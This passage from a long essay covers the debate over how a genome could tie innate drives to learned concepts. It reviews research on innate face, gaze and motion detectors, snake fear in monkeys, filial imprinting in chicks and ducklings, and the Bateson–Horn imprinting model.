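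He also says that empowerment cannot be the only drive, because people with no other drive would keep accumulating wealth and power and rarely spend any on raising children. Empowerment also doesn't fit Byrnes's example of learning that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him, since secret admiration gives Byrnes no new options.

### Kulveit's bodily signals

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Turner overlooked the circuits that already controlled animals' feeding, mating and responses to danger before the cortex evolved. The newer areas of the brain receive signals from these circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state.

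According to Kulveit, the newer areas learn by predicting their inputs, and these bodily signals are among the inputs. A concept that helps predict a pounding heart becomes linked to the fear circuit as it is learned, so nothing has to connect the two afterwards. He points out that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's old fear responses.

Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed the older circuits, and he expects that some of this happens. But he asked what evidence shows that this gives the genome access to abstract concepts. He also couldn't see how bodily signals would make love for one's family easier to explain.

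Kulveit's account doesn't need a search, because learning makes the connection, but it doesn't explain what first sets off the bodily reaction. With an armed stranger, the original cause could be pain, a loud noise or the sight of other people's fear. With an insult like Rita's, something must first have made a child's body react to being thought stupid. If that was a harsh voice or a mocking face, Kulveit's account needs an innate proxy just as Cannell's does.

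### Finding a concept from stored examples

Another commenter suggested that the genome could pick out a concept by example. Suppose it stored ten pictures of trees in some compressed form. Once the brain had developed, an innate process could run through the pictures and find the neuron that responded to them most strongly:

chosen neuron = the i that maximises aᵢ(x₁) + aᵢ(x₂) + … + aᵢ(x₁₀)

Here aᵢ(x₁) is the response of neuron i to the first picture. The commenter's point was that the genome only has to indicate a concept roughly, without defining its exact boundaries. The commenter did not think that brains contain literal pictures of trees. Storage would not be a problem, because ten examples at a kilobyte each would take up about 0.01% of the DNA that natural selection has preserved.

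Ten pictures of trees are also ten pictures of plants, of green things and of the outdoors, so the search could easily pick the wrong neuron. Abstract concepts are even harder to locate. The commenter thought a few clues could identify death: it follows serious illness and pain, it resembles dreamless sleep, and it leaves others unable to do anything. Turner replied that many of these clues are themselves learned concepts, which the genome would have to locate first.

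Another critic pointed out that children often have to learn from adults that death is not a long sleep, and that ideas of death vary widely between cultures. This critic also thought that the fear of death needs no special circuit, because dying would prevent people from getting anything else they want. Most people would hate some outcomes that no gene prepared them for, such as having an arm turn into a balloon animal.

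The commenter answered that the variation doesn't matter as long as the essentials are the same everywhere, and that even people who believe in ghosts accept that the dead have little influence, but conceded that the fear of death might come from other fears. Turner estimated a chance of about 4–8% that indirect schemes of this kind explain a significant part of human thought.

The proposal is more realistic if the examples come from a child's own life. An innate detector would then have to mark the relevant moments as they happen, which is close to what Cannell proposes.

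### Heritability and development

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that people's values are heritable and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to increase with age. He would expect it to fall if genes supplied only a few crude rewards and people learned the rest from experience. Turner answers that genes can influence a trait without encoding any concept, for example by changing how certain brain regions learn. He points out that mathematical ability seems to be heritable although the genome probably contains no mathematics.

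Miller also argued that the genome never has to find anything in the finished brain. Thousands of genes build a finger through steps that no one fully understands, and he sees no reason development could not produce a fear of death in the same way. But a finger does not have to connect to something its owner will learn years later. Another participant compared the blink reflex, which babies have at birth, with the desire for dollar bills. Genes could build the reflex by the same recipe in every baby, but any recipe for the desire has to include a good deal of experience.

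### Direct detection and indirect training

Richard Ngo complained that what one person calls a roundabout method, another might call direct specification. An adult's fear circuit, for example, does respond to the thought of an armed stranger, but by Turner's definition this is not direct specification, because the connection was learned. Turner was similarly strict when a commenter suggested that the genome could have the brain store the face it sees most in early childhood and link that face to reward. He agreed that this was possible but said it probably would not locate the concept of family.

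His argument is strong under this narrow definition. None of his critics described a circuit that could detect, without learning, that one person outranks another. Gradient routing needs something to recognise examples of the concept. A predictable location in the cortex is probably too coarse to pick out a single concept.

The argument is weak against indirect training, in which a crude cue starts the process and learning completes it. Turner himself expects the genome to steer people towards particular values indirectly. Whether this counts as a solution depends on the wording of his three possibilities. If a proxy trains a drive to respond to rank, the genome still hasn't addressed the concept directly, which fits the third possibility. But the drive is now aimed at the right concept, which is what Cannell means by solving the problem.

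## Innate detectors of faces, gaze and threats: tests on newborn and face-deprived animals

Turner and his critics agree that a genome can build circuits that detect simple sensory patterns, but disagree about how much these circuits could help it build in drives aimed at learned concepts. Biologists have studied such detectors since the 1930s, often by showing crude models to very young animals.

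### Releasing mechanisms and exaggerated stimuli

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), proposed that animals inherit releasing mechanisms, circuits that trigger a fixed response when they detect a particular simple stimulus. Their best-known example is the pecking of herring gull chicks. A newly hatched chick pecks at the tip of its parent's yellow bill, near a red spot, and the parent then brings up food.

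In experiments published in 1950, Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck held model gull heads in front of newly hatched chicks and counted the pecks. Chicks pecked much less at a bill without a spot. The colour of the head made hardly any difference. A thin red rod with three white bands near the end got more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Ethologists call such an exaggerated object a supernormal stimulus. Tinbergen also described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than their own.

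The gull data were less clear than most textbook accounts. In Tinbergen's earliest tests, chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. He thought they pecked less at red because they had seen the red-spotted model too often without getting food, so he corrected the figures. Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009 and confirmed the preference for red.

The chicks make this mistake because the circuit responds, roughly, to redness, contrast and a thin moving shape. Nothing in a gull's nest resembles a striped red rod, so the tendency to peck at one never harmed them. An innate proxy for approval should have the same weakness. If it consisted of smiles and warm voices, exaggerated versions of them should work on people even when they come from a salesman.

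Pecking also improves with practice. Jack Hailman, who studied the related laughing gull in the 1960s, found that newly hatched chicks missed the target about two times in three, but two days later they usually hit it. At first they pecked as readily at a model of another species' head as at a model of their own species' head. After about a week in the nest, they preferred their own species. The simple cue kept them pecking at a parent long enough to learn what a parent looks like.

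### Lehrman's objection

In a 1953 critique of Lorenz, Daniel Lehrman argued that calling a behaviour innate explains nothing about how it develops. Raising an animal alone rules out only the experiences that isolation removes. The animal still feels its own body, hears its own voice and practises its own movements, any of which might affect how the behaviour develops.

One of Lehrman's examples was rats raised with nothing to pick up or carry. When later given nesting material in a test cage, they didn't build nests, which suggested that nest-building depends on earlier practice at carrying things. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, a student of Lorenz, suspected that the strange cage had distracted them. He gave inexperienced rats material in their home cages, and most of them built nests. His control removed one explanation based on learning, but it didn't explain how a rat's brain develops the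 ability to build a nest.

For the grounding problem, it matters more whether an animal can detect a face before it has seen one. Experimenters can answer this by controlling what the animal sees, even if they don't know how the detector develops or whether it needs some experience to do so. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) lists experiments in which chicks came to prefer a stuffed hen to a red box two to five hours after stimulation that could not have taught them what a hen looks like, such as running about, being handled or hearing a hen's calls.

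### Newborn babies

Newborn babies look longer at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth than at the same blobs upside down. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, note reports of a preference for faces within minutes of birth. The International Congress of Infant Studies' *At First Sight* describes suggestive evidence that even fetuses respond differently to face-like patterns of light.

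Rosa Salva and colleagues cite an experiment in which newborns preferred a schematic face only when its features were darker than the background, as eyes and mouths usually are. With photographs, newborns also needed normal contrast or light from above to show the preference. In the researchers' own experiment, newborns preferred a photograph of a face to a patterned image with the same colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail.

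A competing explanation is that babies simply prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half. In one experiment, newborns preferred such top-heavy patterns even when they were not faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara respond that neither chicks nor the brain responses of newborns show a general preference for top-heavy patterns. They also argue that no single visual bias can account for the preference for faces, because many features affect it, including symmetry, contrast and the outline of the head. *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?* (2026) still lists innate templates, a top-heavy bias, attention to eyes and rapid learning as possible explanations.

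Brain recordings have given similar results. Kobylkov and Vallortigara describe a study that used EEG, which measures electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, on babies one to four days old. The babies' brains responded more strongly to an upright face-like pattern than to an inverted or scrambled one. The response seemed to come partly from the cortex, although EEG can locate activity only roughly. Studies of slightly older babies have had mixed results, especially when the images appear very briefly, according to Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026) in *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*.

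A day-old baby has already seen several faces, so rapid learning is hard to rule out in humans.

### Chicks that have never seen a face

Chicks can walk and see well soon after hatching, and experimenters can hatch them in the dark. Rosa Salva and Vallortigara (2010), in *Faces are special for newly hatched chicks*, tested two-day-old chicks that had never seen the features of a face. The chicks preferred a schematic face to other patterns, including equally top-heavy ones, and the eye region mattered most.

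Chicks also prefer a stuffed hen to a box covered with scrambled pieces of a hen's skin, which has the same colours and texture. When Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2019), in *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, put nine inexperienced chicks in a running wheel between the two, all nine ran more towards the hen. Rosa Salva and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the hen's head alone attracted chicks as strongly as the whole bird did. So did a hen with its parts in the wrong places, a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, although polecats eat chickens. The detector seems to respond to almost anything with a head, which is enough to pick out the mother in a nest where she is the only large animal.

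In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks* (2024), Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues looked for the neurons involved. They raised chicks for a week in cages without reflective surfaces, and the experimenter wore a black mask. Then they recorded from a higher-order area of the forebrain while showing the chicks an upright schematic face and six alternatives, such as an inverted face, three dots in a different layout, or a single eye.

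Of 540 neurons, 43 (8%) responded to the upright face significantly differently from all six alternatives. When the researchers shuffled the data, about 20 neurons passed the same test by chance, so perhaps half of the 43 are real face neurons. A second analysis is more persuasive because it used all the recorded neurons, rather than only those that already seemed to prefer faces. A computer program given their activity picked out the upright face from eleven images 24% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

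When the program sorted images into faces and non-faces using only the 43 face neurons, it misclassified lopsided faces, with the eyes shifted to one side, as faces about a quarter of the time. Kobylkov and colleagues did not test realistic faces, and they do not know whether these neurons cause the chicks' preference.

Face-selective neurons can arise in a circuit that did not evolve for faces. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image-recognition network on a dataset from which they had removed every image containing a face. The network still developed face-selective units, although they were less specialised than usual. A week of looking at a cage is much poorer training than a large collection of photographs, and the chicks' behavioural preference appears sooner. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a purpose-built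 detector from neural recordings alone.

### A detector and a learner

The psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that two systems handle faces early in life. They called the innate detector CONSPEC and the learning system CONLERN. The process works roughly as follows:

1. CONSPEC, probably located outside the cortex, responds to three dark blobs in the right arrangement and turns the baby's attention towards them.
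2. In a baby's surroundings, most things that fit this pattern are the faces of people who look after it.
3. The baby therefore gets a great deal of practice at looking at faces while its cortex is learning fastest.
4. CONLERN uses this practice to learn what particular faces look like, and comes to recognise individuals.

In chicks, the learning system is responsible for filial imprinting, by which they learn whom to follow. The detector only has to start the learning, which would explain why a baby's preference for a static schematic face fades over the first months, and why five-month-olds are more interested in moving, detailed faces.

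This is close to Cannell's proxy matching, though the detector here mostly determines which examples the learner sees. CONSPEC just makes sure that the baby looks at its mother, without needing to find the concept of "my mother" in the cortex.

Japanese monkeys raised without seeing faces seem to fit the model well. Sgadò, Pross and colleagues (2024) report in *Face processing in animal models* that after months of deprivation, these monkeys preferred both human and monkey faces to objects. When they then saw only one kind of face, their preference narrowed to that kind. However, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) point out in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* that the deprived monkeys' preference for faces over objects was not statistically significant in the original data.

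### Monkeys raised without faces

Arcaro and colleagues raised three rhesus monkeys by hand while wearing welders' masks. The monkeys had toys, furry surrogates and several play sessions a day, and could hear and smell other monkeys. Four control monkeys grew up with normal company.

Adult monkeys have face patches, areas of the visual cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports that these patches emerge gradually, based on repeated scans of normally raised infants. In a comparison with monkeys raised without seeing faces, all four controls had clear face patches by about 200 days of age. The deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no face responses, but their areas for scenes and bodies were normal. Their hand areas were larger on average than those of the controls.

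In pictures that contained both faces and hands, the controls looked more at the faces, while the deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The deprived monkeys had seen hands during feeding and play all their lives.

Arcaro and colleagues conclude that neither face patches nor the interest in faces is innate. They propose that the visual cortex starts with a map of the visual field, in which one part handles whatever the animal looks at directly. In their account, young monkeys learn that faces matter and look straight at them, so face patches form in that part of the map. This would explain why face patches appear in the same place in every monkey without an inherited template. It would also explain how people develop areas for written words, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared a place. *Fusiform face area development correlates with development in higher-order social brain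 regions* notes that the account predicts equal face areas on both sides of the brain, but human face responses eventually become stronger on the right.

Kobylkov and Vallortigara argue that the absence of face patches in face-deprived monkeys doesn't rule out an innate face detector. Long deprivation can damage the cortex, so face patches might have an innate basis that is lost without use. The detector might also lie outside the cortex, in which case the absence of face patches would not show whether it exists. And a brain scanner could miss a few scattered face neurons. Arcaro and colleagues reply that an innate bias that disappears without experience is weak and hard to distinguish from learning. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, face areas in the deprived monkeys never reached normal strength, even after the monkeys began to see faces. This fits a sensitive period, which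 both sides could accept.

The tests came too late to rule out an innate detector. To preserve the deprivation, the researchers showed the monkeys no pictures of faces until they were at least 90 days old. If the early preference for faces fades within months, as it does in babies, the tests would have missed it. Sgadò and colleagues cite a study of three-week-old rhesus monkeys raised without seeing faces, which supported a rough early representation of faces. The experiment with masks is therefore strong evidence that the cortex has to learn about faces, but weaker evidence about what directs a newborn's eyes.

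In a letter about the origins of face areas, Livingstone, the senior member of Arcaro's team, and her co-authors support the idea that an early system outside the cortex guides looking before the cortex takes over. They reject only the idea that this system contains an actual face template.

In humans, touch may replace sight. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that people blind from birth had face-selective responses in the fusiform gyrus when they felt 3D-printed faces. They had presumably touched faces before, so this doesn't show that the area is innate. But it weakens Turner's argument from blindness because, at least for faces, the broad location of the responses seems to be the same as in sighted people.

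### Where the detector might be

Researchers have long suspected that the innate face detector is in the superior colliculus, the midbrain visual area that Marblestone describes. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) found that neurons there responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval, faster than to photographs of real faces.

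Newborns and chicks prefer upright faces to inverted ones, but neurons in the superior colliculus of adult monkeys respond, on average, about equally to both. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, recorded from 146 of these neurons in two monkeys. The neurons responded faster and more strongly to face-like drawings than to drawings with the same features in random positions. The difference between upright and inverted faces was detectable only in the combined activity of many neurons, 50 to 100 milliseconds after the image appeared.

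Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, also found a weak difference between responses to upright and inverted faces. Using the activity of 222 neurons, a computer program distinguished faces from other objects with about 80% accuracy within 60 milliseconds. It distinguished upright from inverted faces with only 59% accuracy in the early part of the response and 67% later, where chance was 50%.

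Yu and colleagues then temporarily shut down the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex. Visual responses in the superior colliculus almost disappeared, including the preference for faces. So in adult monkeys, this supposedly independent detector relies on signals that pass through the early visual cortex. If the same is true at birth, the division between a learning cortex and an innate brainstem with its own senses is less clean than Byrnes and Marblestone suggest. However, the early visual cortex might only detect edges, and a simple model of it that Yu and colleagues built could separate faces from objects. Nobody in these studies recorded from newborn monkeys, and the wiring could differ at that age.

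The amygdala, a structure involved in emotion and social behaviour, is another candidate. Mayer and colleagues showed inexperienced chicks either a stuffed hen or the scrambled version. In part of the amygdala, the chicks that saw the hen had about two-thirds more neurons that had recently been active. Each group had only eight chicks.

### Direct gaze

A baby that detects gaze as well as faces could tell when somebody is paying attention to it, not just that somebody is there. Detecting attention is closer to what a drive for approval or rank would need. Rosa Salva and colleagues list experiments in which newborns preferred faces looking straight at them to faces looking away, and open eyes to closed ones.

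Rosa Salva and colleagues suggest that the face detector alone may be enough to produce these preferences. When an eye looks straight ahead, its dark iris sits in the middle with white on both sides, forming a dark blob in the expected position. The blob moves off centre when the eye turns and vanishes when it closes. Later work by Teresa Farroni's group supports this interpretation, since newborns did not show the preference when the face was upside down.

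A newborn can prefer direct gaze without knowing that another person can see it. The preference still brings the baby into eye contact with people who are likely to smile, talk and respond, and the baby can learn from these exchanges what attention means. Gaze can also direct learning about other things, as in a computer model that uses a crude cue from moving hands to learn to tell where people are looking.

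Some innate preferences may concern how two animals relate to each other. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) showed moving dots to 240 newly hatched chicks. The dots traced the outlines of two walking hens, either face to face or back to back. Females spent slightly more time near the hens that faced each other, while males showed no preference. Neither sex was more likely to approach the facing pair first. An innate detector of such relations would be valuable for learning about rank, because rank is a relation between individuals, but this study is only weak evidence for one.

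Like faces and eyes, motion can be a cue of this kind. Torabian and Grossman (2023), in *When shapes are more than shapes*, note that newborn babies look more at shapes that start moving by themselves, and that inexperienced chicks prefer animal-like motion.

### Snakes, flowers and learned fear

Rhesus monkeys from the wild are usually terrified of snakes, but monkeys raised in a laboratory usually aren't and will reach over a toy snake to get food. In the 1980s the psychologist Susan Mineka and her colleagues let young laboratory monkeys watch wild-born monkeys panic at snakes. Most of the young monkeys soon became strongly afraid too, and were still afraid three months later.

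Michael Cook and Mineka then tested whether monkeys could learn to fear any object this way. They edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey appeared to react to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, some flowers or a toy rabbit. Monkeys who watched the tapes learned to fear the snake and the crocodile, but not the flowers or the rabbit. Since the frightened monkey behaved identically in every tape, the difference had to come from the object.

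A further experiment, published in 1990, tested whether snakes are simply easier to notice or remember than flowers. Cook and Mineka used the videotaped snakes and flowers as signals in a puzzle that monkeys had to solve for food. The monkeys learned equally quickly with either signal, so their difficulty with flowers was limited to learning to fear them.

Psychologists call this prepared learning. The monkeys seem to inherit a rough detector for snake-like things, and they learn to fear those things from another monkey's alarm. They do not inherit a working fear of snakes, since inexperienced monkeys show little of it. The detector also responds to toys, an error as predictable as the gull chick's pecking at a red rod. Lehrman would still ask what else in a laboratory monkey's upbringing contributes to the detector.

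Laboratory monkeys stayed calm when they saw a snake, and seeing another monkey's terror did not make them afraid of flowers. The two crude cues together, a snake and a frightened monkey, produced a lasting fear of snakes. Because the fear depended on both cues, experience could determine whether it developed. Mineka and Cook found that most monkeys who had first watched others behave calmly around snakes did not become afraid when they later saw a monkey panic.

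City children fear snakes more often than cars, a pattern that Tooby and colleagues cited as evidence against conditioning. Prepared learning could also explain this pattern, without a full innate concept of a snake. A parent's shriek at a snake on television may be enough to make a child afraid of snakes, while a parent's shout at the kerb teaches the child to stop and look, usually without making the child afraid of cars.

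## Filial imprinting: rearing experiments with young birds

A newly hatched chick has to learn to stay close to one particular hen, and no gene can specify what she looks like. It does this through filial imprinting, the rapid early learning by which chicks, ducklings and goslings come to recognise and follow their mother. Douglas Spalding first described it in the nineteenth century and Konrad Lorenz made it famous, according to *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*. Sexual imprinting, which affects whom a bird later courts, is a separate process.

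Imprinting doesn't seem to be a form of conditioning. Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik (2019), in *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity*, note that neither hens nor mother ducks feed their young, and that a bird will imprint on an object even if nothing predictable follows from seeing it. In the laboratory, the object is often a box that provides no food, warmth or shelter.

### The standard experiment

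Experimenters first make sure the chick has seen nothing. In *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, Lemaire (2020) moved eggs into separate opaque boxes three days before hatching, kept everything in darkness and used night-vision goggles to tell male chicks from females.

The chick then sees one object for a fixed time. In many of the experiments described by McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, the chick stands in a running wheel and watches either a red box or a blue cylinder, which rotates and glows from within. Later it chooses between the object it knows and the one it has never seen. Researchers calculate a preference score from how much it runs towards each:

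preference score = 100 × approach towards the familiar object ÷ total approach

A score of 50 means no preference, and 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object. Some chicks train with the box and others with the cylinder, so researchers can tell learning from a general preference for red.

Fifteen minutes with the box or the cylinder can produce a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour produces about the same preference score, but makes the preference harder to change if the chick later spends time with the other object. With more exposure, chicks learn fine details. After a total of 200 minutes with a stuffed jungle fowl, a bird that resembles the presumed wild ancestor of the chicken, they could tell it from another stuffed jungle fowl with similar plumage.

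The preference changes with the length of exposure. In one experiment, chicks saw either a red or a yellow object and could then press a pedal to see one of the two colours. After 15 minutes of exposure they worked to see the new colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, suggests that a brief preference for slight novelty helps a chick get to know its mother from different angles. The experiment also suggests that the sight of the familiar object had become rewarding in itself, since the chicks pressed the pedal only to see it.

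### What attracts a chick before it has learned anything

Inexperienced chicks prefer a stuffed hen mainly because of her head and neck, but this preference doesn't appear in chicks that sit quietly in a dark incubator. It needs a trigger, such as handling or exposure to light, about 10 to 40 hours after hatching. McCabe thinks mild stress triggers the preference because in nature it would often mean that the chick was alone and needed to find other chickens.

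Movement also attracts inexperienced chicks. To separate movement from appearance, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) filmed a walking hen and reduced the image to 13 points of light on its main joints (*Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*). They tested 765 chicks, each once. Two hours after hatching, a chick spent half an hour on a treadmill in the dark. It then spent six minutes in a runway with a screen at each end, each showing a different moving pattern, while the researchers timed how long it stayed near each screen.

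The chicks preferred dots that moved like a walking hen to dots that moved at random, and to a single frame of the hen animation turning like a solid object. But they did not prefer the walking hen to a scrambled version, in which the researchers had shifted every dot by a centimetre without changing how it moved. People who watched the scrambled version no longer saw a hen, although the dots still looked like some kind of animal. The chicks also found dots that moved like a walking cat as attractive as the walking hen, even though cats prey on chicks.

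Vallortigara and colleagues conclude that the chicks were responding to semi-rigid motion. When an animal walks, two points on the same part of a limb stay the same distance apart, while their distance from points on the body changes. Hens, cats and people all move this way, but a rolling stone does not.

Lemaire and Vallortigara (2022), in *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, list several simpler cues. Chicks prefer objects that start moving by themselves, change speed or travel in line with their long axis. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, found that newly hatched chicks also approach red or large objects, which would help them choose a hen over another chick.

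Two later studies replicated the preference for objects that change speed. But when Lemaire tried to replicate a reported preference for slowly rotating objects, the chicks either had no clear preference or spent more time near the fast ones.

### The brain region that stores the object

The predisposition and the learning depend on different parts of the brain. A small region of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), stores information about the object the chick has imprinted on. Chicks do not imprint if researchers remove the IMM from both sides of the brain before training. These chicks can still learn to tell two objects apart for a reward, so the operation doesn't blind them or prevent all learning.

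A survey of several such lesion experiments gave the first sign that there were two separate processes. Lesions to the IMM eliminated chicks' preference for the object they had been trained with if it was artificial, such as a coloured box or cylinder, but only weakened it if the object was a stuffed jungle fowl. The remaining attraction to the jungle fowl came from the predisposition, which does not need the IMM. But chicks without an IMM could not learn to tell one stuffed jungle fowl from another, so they could not become attached to a particular hen.

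A drug that depletes the brain chemical noradrenaline also separates the two processes. It impairs imprinting but doesn't abolish the predisposition.

Stimulating the IMM can create a preference. Researchers applied electrical pulses to the IMM of chicks for a total of five hours, at one of two frequencies, and then showed the chicks flashing lights. The chicks approached the light that flashed at the same frequency as the pulses they had received. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain did not have this effect. So activity in the IMM can determine what a chick approaches, even if that activity did not come from the eyes.

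Researchers know less about where the predispositions are located. McCabe reports that a live, moving chick activated the septum and the preoptic area more than a rotating model of a chick did. An object that changed speed by itself also activated both areas. The preoptic area adjoins the hypothalamus, so this roughly fits the view that innate social drives belong to the steering subsystem. Chicks that preferred a jungle fowl and chicks that preferred a scrambled one showed no significant difference in activity in the tectum, the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus. This is slight evidence against the idea that the innate detector for a hen's face is there.

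### How the sensitive period opens and closes

A cue like "large, moving and nearby" reliably identifies the mother only while a bird is very young. A few weeks later, it would fit a cow or a farmer just as well. The sensitive period usually lasts a few days, so most of the learning happens while the cue is reliable.

The start of the sensitive period depends partly on a built-in timetable. In ducklings, readiness to imprint is closely related to the time since the embryo began to develop. Imprinting also depends on thyroid hormone, which peaks around hatching. Drugs that stop the body from making the hormone's active form, T3, prevent imprinting. Injections of T3 can extend the sensitive period by several days, though not beyond about ten days after hatching. T3 also strengthens the preference for animal-like motion, so it may prepare a chick both to notice its mother and to learn what she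 looks like.

Imprinting helps to close the period. Once a chick has become attached to one object, it stays close to it and avoids unfamiliar ones, so it has little chance to become attached to anything else. It can still learn, however. In one experiment, chicks saw a green ball and later a blue one, or the reverse. They quickly came to prefer the first ball, but switched after long exposure to the second. In a later study, the original preference returned if the chicks then spent three days alone.

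Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, tracked chicks continuously for six days. After three days with one object, chicks given a choice between it and a new object spent 69% of their time near the familiar one, and this preference was stable. After only one day, the result depended on the object. Chicks shown a blue cube kept preferring it for the next five days. Chicks shown a green hourglass spent 65% of their time near it on the first day of testing, but two days later they had no preference (52%). Chicks naturally favour red and blue over green and yellow, and Lemaire and colleagues conclude that such predispositions can override a learned preference that is not yet well established.

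Wright and Kelly (2017), in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*, write that birds never forget what they imprinted on. These experiments suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for artificial objects. It may hold for live hens, since some studies found that chicks did not switch after first imprinting on one.

### The Bateson and Horn model

In 1994, Patrick Bateson and Gabriel Horn published a computer model of how a chick's brain might combine innate and learned influences on what the chick approaches. The model has three layers. Units in the analysis layer respond to features such as size, shape and colour, units in the recognition layer have no fixed meaning at first, and the executive layer controls whether the chick approaches. Adjustable links run from the analysis layer to the recognition layer, and from there to the executive layer. Other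 links run directly from the analysis layer to the executive layer.

All these links follow a version of the Hebbian rule, under which connections between units that are active together grow stronger:

- If both the sending and the receiving unit are active, the link becomes stronger.
- If only the receiving unit is active, the link becomes weaker, at a quarter of the rate.
- If the receiving unit is inactive, the link does not change.

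When the model chick first sees a red box, one of its recognition units happens to be the most active, because activity in these units fluctuates at random. That unit's links to the signals from the box grow stronger, and it suppresses the other recognition units, so it comes to represent the box. Its link to approach strengthens in the same way, and from then on seeing the box makes the chick approach.

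The direct links can carry a predisposition, such as the attraction to a hen's head. This would explain the lesion results. Without the recognition layer, the model loses what it has learned about the box, but a hen's head can still trigger approach through the direct links. The model also produces a sensitive period without a timer, because learning about one object strengthens some pathways and weakens the alternatives.

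The model is a counterexample to Turner's first premise. Chance determines which recognition unit will represent the mother, so the unit could differ between two genetically identical chicks. The genome only has to provide adjustable links from all the recognition units to approach behavior, and experience selects the right link. Byrnes's algorithm for imprinting also relies on learning to make the connection.

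The model has an advantage over a human brain because its recognition layer contains almost nothing else when the mother first appears. In an adult cortex, thousands of learned concepts might be active at once, and this rule would strengthen the links from all of them.

Some evidence supports the model's learning rule. Researchers trained chicks with one object for two hours, trained some of them with a second object for another three hours, and measured how much their preference for the first object declined. From this they estimated that strengthening is about 4.3 times as powerful as weakening, close to the factor of 4 that Bateson and Horn had assumed.

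Recordings from the brain fit the model less well. The number of IMM neurons that respond to the object rises, falls and then rises again over the first day, whereas the response should rise steadily if training simply strengthened connections within a group of neurons. The outcome also depends on sleep. Chicks that rested in the dark from about 5 to 11 hours after training began had an average preference score of 85. Chicks whose running wheel turned briefly every half hour during that time scored only 56, even though they could rest afterwards. McCabe concludes that a simple Hebbian group of neurons cannot explain the memory. The model may still be right that a learned representation becomes connected to approach, but the brain must form and keep the memory through a more complicated process.

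### Ducklings that imprinted on "same" or "different"

Rank is a relation between people, not an object like a box or a hen. In *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, Martinho and Kacelnik (2016) tested whether ducklings could imprint on a relation between two objects.

Each duckling spent 25 minutes with a pair of objects moving in a circle. The two objects were either the same or different in shape, or the same or different in colour. After half an hour in the dark, the duckling had ten minutes to follow either of two new pairs. For example, a duckling that had seen two spheres might choose between two pyramids and a cube paired with a cuboid. It had never seen any of these shapes, so it could not choose by recognising an object.

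Life Lines' *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* (2016) reports that 32 of 47 ducklings in the shape experiment preferred the pair with the familiar relation. In the colour experiment, 45 of 66 did. The combined rate is 68%, which Live Science's *These Ducks Aren't Lame* also reports. If the ducklings had chosen at random, a majority this large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

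Other animals need far more training to learn this relation. Wright and Kelly had trained pigeons and monkeys to report whether two pictures were the same or different. The animals took 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn the task with the first eight pictures, and even then they performed at chance with new ones. The monkeys needed a set of 128 pictures, and the pigeons 256, before they did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones. The tasks differ, though, because a duckling only has to follow one of two pairs, while the pigeons and monkeys had to give a different answer to each relation.

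The duckling result is also disputed. Critics objected to the way the researchers had decided which pair each duckling preferred.

In *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, Hupé (2017) reanalysed the data with a method he considered more robust and questioned the conclusion. He did not think his reanalysis refuted the result, but said it made the work look like a "promising pilot study", according to Cosmos' *Double doubts on duckling data*. Martinho and Kacelnik replied that their original analysis suited the experiment best.

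Even if the preference is real, the ducklings may not have compared the two objects. Two identical objects form a more symmetrical pattern than two different ones, and two objects of different colours form a more varied pattern than two of the same colour. A duckling could respond to symmetry or variety in the whole scene without having any concept of "same".

Martinho-Truswell and colleagues therefore tested whether ducklings can imprint on variety alone. They showed 12 ducklings a series of multicoloured cubes and another 12 a series of single-coloured cubes, while a control group of 12 saw none. All the ducklings then chose between a new multicoloured cube and a new single-coloured one. Of the ducklings that had seen multicoloured cubes, 10 preferred the multicoloured cube in the first test, but this preference had disappeared by the fifth test. The ducklings that had seen single-coloured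 cubes did not differ significantly from the controls. The groups were small, and the new multicoloured cube contained colours the ducklings had already seen. Still, the result makes it more plausible that visual variety explains at least the colour experiment.

On either explanation, the ducklings did more than match a stored picture. In the University of Oxford's *Bird-brained?* (2016), Martinho points out that a duckling with only a visual snapshot of its mother would lose her when she spread her wings or sat low in the water. A more general description would let it keep following her.

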